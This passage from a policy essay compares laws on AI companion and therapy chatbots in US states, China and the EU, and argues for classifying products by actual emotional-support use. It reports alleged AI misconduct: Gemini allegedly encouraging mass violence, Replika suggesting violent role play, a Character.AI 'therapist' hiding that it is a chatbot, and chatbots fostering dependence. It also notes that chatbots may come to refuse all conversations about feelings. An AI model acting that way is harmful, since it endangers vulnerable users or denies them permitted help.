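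| State | Ruder: bans | Tobey and colleagues: mental-health bot laws | Moen: therapy or mental-health chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado | Yes | No | No |
| Utah | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware | No | Yes | No |

Much of the disagreement is probably about which laws to call bans. Tobey and colleagues describe the laws of Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as covering bots that are designed for mental health care or present themselves as able to provide it. Such laws would normally not cover a general assistant that makes no such claim. They discuss Colorado under its companion law, which restricts claims to be a licensed professional, including a dietitian or attorney. A company can comply with a rule about claims by changing what its chatbot says about itself, without changing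 how it talks with users about depression.

### China: user numbers and signs of dependence

China's rules for human-like AI services cover how people use a product in more detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, on April 10, 2026. It took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises it article by article.

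The Measures cover services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". They exclude services without such interaction, such as customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research. This exclusion may not cover the invented assistant, although it resembles a work assistant, because 100,000 of its users have ongoing emotional interaction with it. Its provider could argue that the assistant does not simulate a personality. The Measures probably do not apply to foreign providers in any case.

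A provider must assess its service's safety and send a report to the provincial authorities before launching the service or adding human-like features to an existing product. The assessment must cover how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages. The provider must repeat both steps when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This threshold is very low for a general assistant, and neither SB 243 nor New York's two laws have one like it.

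Other duties depend on the individual user. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind them that the content comes from AI, and do so again after every two hours of continuous use. If someone expresses extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the service detects a threat to life, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it is supposed to have collected in advance. Providers may not design a service to replace real social interaction, or cater to users so much that they become dependent.

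The Measures prohibit virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other human-like service.

Like the "Guardian Angel" that the Dresden researchers proposed, these duties are suited to addressing gradual harm but depend on monitoring private conversations. The Measures also ban content that violates "socialist core values", so a user in distress may not want a company that must enforce that ban to read what they write. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service, and app stores must check that the service's assessment is complete.

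### Enforcement

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The inquiry covered both makers of general assistants and makers of companion apps, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer. The FTC used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can inform later cases but does not itself lead to fines or orders to change a product.

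Most of the visible pressure on chatbot companies has come from lawsuits under older laws. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found at least 75 suits in federal and state courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. According to Levy, the states relied on their consumer-protection laws, which apply whether or not ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

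One case in NPR's report raises doubts about what the companion laws require. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after developing a relationship with Google's general assistant, Gemini. His family alleges that Gemini also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. If so, Gemini had already done the main thing SB 243 requires for an adult at risk of suicide. Gavalas was also too old for the strictest protections, which end at 18.

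### Objections and replies

Critics of New York's new law argue that it is unclear what the law prohibits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a teenager asks which of two opening paragraphs is better and the assistant answers "I prefer the second", it may have given a personal opinion. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that Gluck contrasted the law with California's approach, which relies more on assessments, testing and audits than on a list of forbidden behaviour.

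The attorney general can reduce the uncertainty by issuing rules. Precise definitions also have a drawback, because companies can avoid them through product design or legal drafting. NPR reports that the technology industry had heavy input into many of the state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 will exempt most of the popular chatbots. A clear definition doesn't help a parent whose child uses an exempt chatbot. Vagueness is easier to defend in a definition of which products a law covers than in a list of forbidden sentences, because a company unsure what the list forbids may make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings with teenagers at all.

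Free speech is a more serious legal threat to these laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that such an order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can, so the courts will have to decide. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In an early ruling in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech at all.

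The risk differs from rule to rule. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI adds a fact without suppressing any speech. States have long required therapists to hold licences, and a false claim to hold one has little protection. New York's prohibition on personal opinions looks much more vulnerable, because it restricts what a chatbot may express on any subject, harmful or not. Its defenders would have to argue that it regulates the design of a product for children.

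Finally, a ban on AI therapy may take help away from people who have no alternative. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. Nevada's social workers campaigned for the law, and *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, counters that companies were flooding the market with "therapy" that lacked credentials, oversight or accountability. Social workers have a professional interest in keeping out competitors, but the danger they describe is real.

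Oddly, though, the laws restrict Therabot, which reduced symptoms in a randomised trial under staff supervision, more than general assistants that have never been through such a trial. A company could not offer Therabot to the public in Nevada, because its makers built it specifically to treat mental illness, and in Illinois a licensed professional would have to conduct the therapy. General assistants remain available in both states to anyone who wants to talk about their depression. Neither statute exempts products that the FDA has authorised as medical devices. Adding an exemption would answer much of the Reason Foundation's objection while still preventing companies with no evidence from selling their chatbots as therapists.

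## Whether actual use should change the classification

Therabot and general assistants might receive more equal treatment if laws classified products by their actual use. The argument for such a rule runs as follows:

1. A product's class should track the risk it poses.
2. That risk depends on how people actually use the product.
3. Providers can observe how people use it.
4. Therefore, enough sensitive use should change the class.

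Sensitive use here means seeking emotional support or help with a mental illness. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the duties that come with the new class would do more good than harm.

### Risk and predictability

A classification that followed risk exactly could change every week, and companies could not plan for it. The provider of a coding assistant needs to know its duties before launch, and it does not decide what users talk about. If a popular companion app closed and its users moved to the assistant, the assistant could enter a stricter class even if its provider had not changed it.

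This is a real drawback, but legislators can limit it. They could average use over six months and give providers several more months to comply. They could also set the threshold for leaving the class below the one for entering it, so that a product near the threshold would not keep moving in and out. Businesses already cope with something similar when their sales pass the threshold for charging VAT.

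The idea that risk depends on use has good support. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise through ongoing interactions and can't be fully specified in advance. A programmer might use an assistant for a year without trouble, then come to depend on it after a bereavement. No assessment before release could have identified this person as vulnerable.

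The amount of use measures exposure, which is only part of risk. If three million people confide in an assistant, most of them may be no worse off, or even slightly better off. Their number is a good reason to make the provider find out how they are doing, but a weaker reason to presume that the product is dangerous.

### Counting users without reading everything

OpenAI and Anthropic have already published estimates of emotional use, so the largest providers can observe it. The main objection is privacy, because someone who confides in an assistant may not want the company to analyse the conversation, even if only a machine reads it.

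A count requires less monitoring than one might expect. Suppose that 3% of an assistant's users seek emotional support, and the provider wants to estimate this share to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The number of randomly chosen users it has to check is about

1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 112,000

For an assistant with 100 million users, that is about one user in 900, and the provider could avoid analyzing everyone else's conversations. As with OpenAI's crisis estimates, the classifier's mistakes could matter more than the sample size, so a regulator would have to test the classifier as well as collect the results.

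Helping a particular user in a crisis is more intrusive, because the provider has to monitor that user's conversation. A person could reasonably accept the count and still object to the individual monitoring that China's rules require.

A harder problem is that a rule based on use can reward providers for not tracking it. If a model's class changes only when its provider knows about sensitive use, the easiest way to avoid the change is to keep no usage statistics. US medical device law already creates a mild form of this incentive.

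Goutbeek describes a related problem in Europe. Researchers who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to register it and get it approved as a medical device, even though the same patients can already use it freely at home. He proposes letting academics and clinicians study such use without having to comply with medical device law.

The obvious remedy is to require providers above a certain size to do the count, using a method the regulator has approved. It would then be illegal for a large company to avoid the rules by choosing not to count.

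### The cost to everyone else

If 3% of users seek emotional support, the other 97% may resent reminders and cautious answers meant for someone else, but many useful duties would never affect them. A provider can test its model in long simulated conversations, consult clinicians and report serious harm without changing anything for a programmer. It can also show reminders only in the conversations that need them. Age checks are harder to limit to some users, because a provider has to check everyone to find out who is a minor.

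Testing costs far more per user for a small product than for a large one. Suppose a proper testing programme costs $10 million a year. For an assistant with 100 million users, that is 10 cents per user, or $3.33 for each of the three million who seek support. For an app with 200,000 users, it is $50 per user, which might force the app to close. This is an argument for duties that grow with the number of users, although people who rely on a small app would then have less protection.

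### Two products and four triggers

Legislators who accept the argument still have to decide what to count. Suppose that use of the invented assistant has drifted further, so that 3% of its 100 million users now seek emotional support instead of one in a thousand. A dedicated wellbeing app has 200,000 users, and 95% of them use it for support. The numbers of people are

100,000,000 × 0.03 = 3,000,000

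for the assistant and

200,000 × 0.95 = 190,000

for the app. A rule for products with mostly emotional use would cover the app and exempt the assistant. A rule for products with more than a million such users would do the reverse.

About 16 times as many people seek support from the assistant as from the app, so the app would have to be about 16 times as harmful per person to do as much total harm. Some apps may be that harmful, especially if their makers encourage dependence, but that is a lot to assume about all of them.

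The share would also fall if the assistant attracted more programmers, even if the same three million people still confided in it.

| Trigger | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations or users | Finding products that people use mainly for support | Falls when unrelated use grows, and exempts nearly every general assistant |
| Number of people | Estimating how many could come to harm | Misses small but dangerous products |
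| Serious incidents | Showing that harm has occurred | Comes late, and depends on someone connecting the harm with the product |
| Provider's knowledge | Holding a company responsible for what it could have prevented | Rewards ignorance, and is hard to prove |

A raw count of incidents mostly reflects size, even though incidents seem the most direct measure of danger. Suppose each person who seeks support has a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm each week. The assistant would then have three incidents a week, and the app would have one about every five weeks. With a threshold of ten incidents, the assistant would enter the stricter class in less than a month and the app after about a year. Even if the app were ten times as dangerous per person, it would still have fewer incidents than the assistant. A regulator would have to divide the incidents by the number of people seeking support,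 so it would need to count those people anyway.

For a general assistant, the number of people who use it for emotional support therefore seems the best first trigger for changing its classification. Regulators can measure it before anyone is harmed, and a provider cannot lower it by attracting more programmers, as it could with a percentage of users. Serious incidents could then justify stricter duties. Small dedicated apps need a different rule, and laws based on function or marketing already cover many of them.

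### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

The EU already classifies some services by how many people use them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines, places the heaviest duties on the largest of them. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly one resident in ten. The Commission must adjust the figure if the EU's population changes by at least 5%.

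On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

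However, the designation may not cover conversations in which people seek emotional support. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million EU users, more than three times the threshold, counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce may never search the web. The decision does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service.

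They also see a case for including the chat function. The DSA requires a provider to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. If that argument succeeds, OpenAI will have to consider how its assistant affects people who confide in it, whatever the product's intended purpose. Approved outside researchers could also request data to study the risks, though they would need strong safeguards for such private material.

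The DSA eases some of the worry about legal uncertainty because providers know the threshold in advance and have four months to comply after designation. A service can also leave the class, as the adult site Stripchat did in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Even with a clear threshold, Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission also relies on companies to provide their own user numbers, as Euronews (2025) reported while the Commission was still assessing ChatGPT.

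The threshold counts users regardless of what they use a service for, so 45 million people looking up recipes would count the same as 45 million people in distress. The kind of use matters only afterwards, when the provider assesses the risks. This order also makes sense for emotional support, because a simple count would determine which providers have to investigate, and their findings would determine what they have to change.

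The DSA as it stands might not cover the invented assistant, though. If the assistant has 30 million monthly users in the EU, it is below the threshold, even though 3% of them would be 900,000 people seeking support. If it cannot search the web, it may not count as a search engine, however many people use it. CCDH (2026), the campaign group that tested ChatGPT with fictional 13-year-olds, wants the EU to add "online chatbots" as a category when it reviews the DSA in 2027.

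### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU has no specific law on AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out in a briefing for the European Parliament. Consumer law may fill part of this gap. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the act would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

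EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes Article 10 of the act, which would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The rule does not depend on the trader's business model, so it would presumably apply to the company behind a chat assistant. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

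The proposal also redefines vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement or severe depression could qualify. This definition is a better fit than the AI Act's narrower ban on exploitation for people who become vulnerable while using a product.

Some of the new duties would depend on what a company knows. A company could not use profiling to set personalised prices in a way likely to cause harm if it knew "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer was vulnerable. A similar rule would protect minors from advertising based on profiling. But companies would not have to process additional personal data to find out who is vulnerable or under age. This protects privacy, but it could also benefit a provider that never examined how its users were feeling, because that provider could hardly be reasonably certain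 that any of them was vulnerable.

Another rule avoids the problem because it depends on the type of data used. Under it, traders could not target advertising with profiles that use sensitive personal data, which includes health data. A provider that used someone's messages about depression to choose which advertisements to show them would probably break this rule, however its assistant was classified.

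The proposal would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Sceptics call the proposal too weak. It is also unclear how well it suits conversational products. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect people well when they deal with AI agents.

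Before the proposal appeared, the industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) raised the more basic objection that Europe's problem was "inconsistent and insufficient enforcement" of existing law rather than gaps in it. This is partly right, since much manipulation is already illegal, but few existing duties cover a general assistant that merely serves vulnerable users badly.

### What BEUC and Goutbeek would change

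In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC called for rules requiring companies to turn off by default any feature that may cause addiction-like behaviour. This is a stronger rule than requiring an off switch, because a person who already depends on a chatbot is unlikely to look for the setting.

BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), written with students at the French university Sciences Po, examines companion chatbots. The researchers tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI using fictional vulnerable users. Replika at first rejected violent role play but later made suggestions for it, and a "therapist" on Character.AI did not remind the user that it was a chatbot. The report recommends banning AI systems that pose as therapists or other regulated professionals. It also recommends that the AI Act recognise psychological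 harm even without physical harm, and that more immersive companions meet stricter standards.

These recommendations would help many users, but the report defines a companion by its marketed purpose and excludes general assistants. It would therefore cover the wellbeing app but not the assistant, even though 16 times as many people seek support from the assistant. Users can also be hard to count. Snap reports 94.7 million monthly users in the EU, but the researchers who ran the tests could not tell how many of them talk to My AI.

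Goutbeek comes closest to arguing for reclassification. He wants the Digital Fairness Act to create a category between ordinary consumer products and certified medical devices. Providers would be placed in it based on "observable use patterns rather than product marketing". They would have to involve clinicians in the design, monitor outcomes and direct users to professional care where appropriate. Their chatbots could not use guilt to keep users in a conversation. Users could also take their data to another service, which would make it easier to leave a chatbot they had grown attached to.

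Providers could avoid these duties by actively discouraging health-related use. This gives them a fair choice, but some might have their assistants refuse every conversation about depression. A better rule would require even providers that opt out to respond safely.

Goutbeek would also restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. OpenAI announced advertising for ChatGPT's free version in January 2026. Advertising revenue tends to grow with the time people spend in a product, whereas a subscriber who talks less costs the company less. The restriction would therefore weaken the incentive to encourage dependence, but it could also end free access for some users. Goutbeek replies that a tool with real medical benefits should go through medical approval, and that people lose little if a tool that doesn't work is no longer free. This overlooks the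 many conversations that have value without being treatment.

His third proposal, a testing body similar to the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), does not require a new class. Euro NCAP has crash-tested cars and published star ratings since 1997, but it cannot ban cars. In one study Goutbeek cites, five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. A similar body could test popular assistants for sycophancy, manipulation and poor answers in a crisis, in several languages. It would not need to read private conversations, and companies could not avoid the tests by declining to collect statistics. However, conversations are harder to standardise than crashes, and no simulated user has yet reproduced a year of dependence on an assistant.

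### The same model in four cases

The table shows how existing rules apply to four versions of the example. The assumptions are that the developer rated the model High in cybersecurity, that the products work only in text, and that their materials properly exclude the AI Act's listed high-risk uses. Another company makes the wellbeing app in the last row.

| Case | Developer tier | EU AI Act class | Medical device? | US state law |
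|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant as sold, for writing and coding | High | Transparency risk | Not in the EU or UK; arguable in the US if the provider knows of widespread medical use | Probably a companion in California; outside New York's companion law, but inside its 2027 rules for minors |
| A user tells the assistant to act as a therapist | High | Transparency risk, because the user does not set the intended purpose | As above; one request is weak evidence of the provider's intent | As above; Nevada would have to show that the provider knowingly programmed the role |
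| The maker advertises the assistant for emotional support | High | Transparency risk, unless it becomes a device that needs an outside assessment | No, if it offers low-risk everyday support; yes, if the maker promises to treat depression | Probably a companion in California and possibly in New York; advertising it as therapy would break the law in Illinois and Nevada |
| A wellbeing app built on the model | High for the model; none for the app | Transparency risk, with the same exception | The same test, applied to the app maker's claims | Probably a companion in California; in New York, depends on its design; unlawful in Nevada if specifically programmed to provide mental health care, and in Illinois if it provides therapy |

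In the second case, a regulator can learn almost nothing about the product from a single request to play a therapist. A million such requests would be use drift, but EU law would treat each as one person's unintended use. BEUC argues that companies should install safeguards to stop users from steering a product toward an unintended use. That would give the provider a duty in this case, although no safeguard will stop every user who keeps rewording the request.

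In the last two cases, a chatbot can fall under medical device law even if its maker does not name an illness. The European Commission considers that a chatbot is likely to be a medical device if its maker markets it as "guiding users through therapeutic interventions". Under this test, a chatbot advertised as "someone to talk to at night" is probably not a medical device, while one advertised as "a guided course of cognitive behavioural therapy" probably is, even if neither advertisement mentions depression.

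If a duty applied once one million people used a product for emotional support, the first row of the table would change most. The provider of the assistant as sold would have to assess its effects on the three million people who confide in it, and could not remove that duty by rewriting its website. The app has 190,000 such users, so it would remain under the rules in the table.
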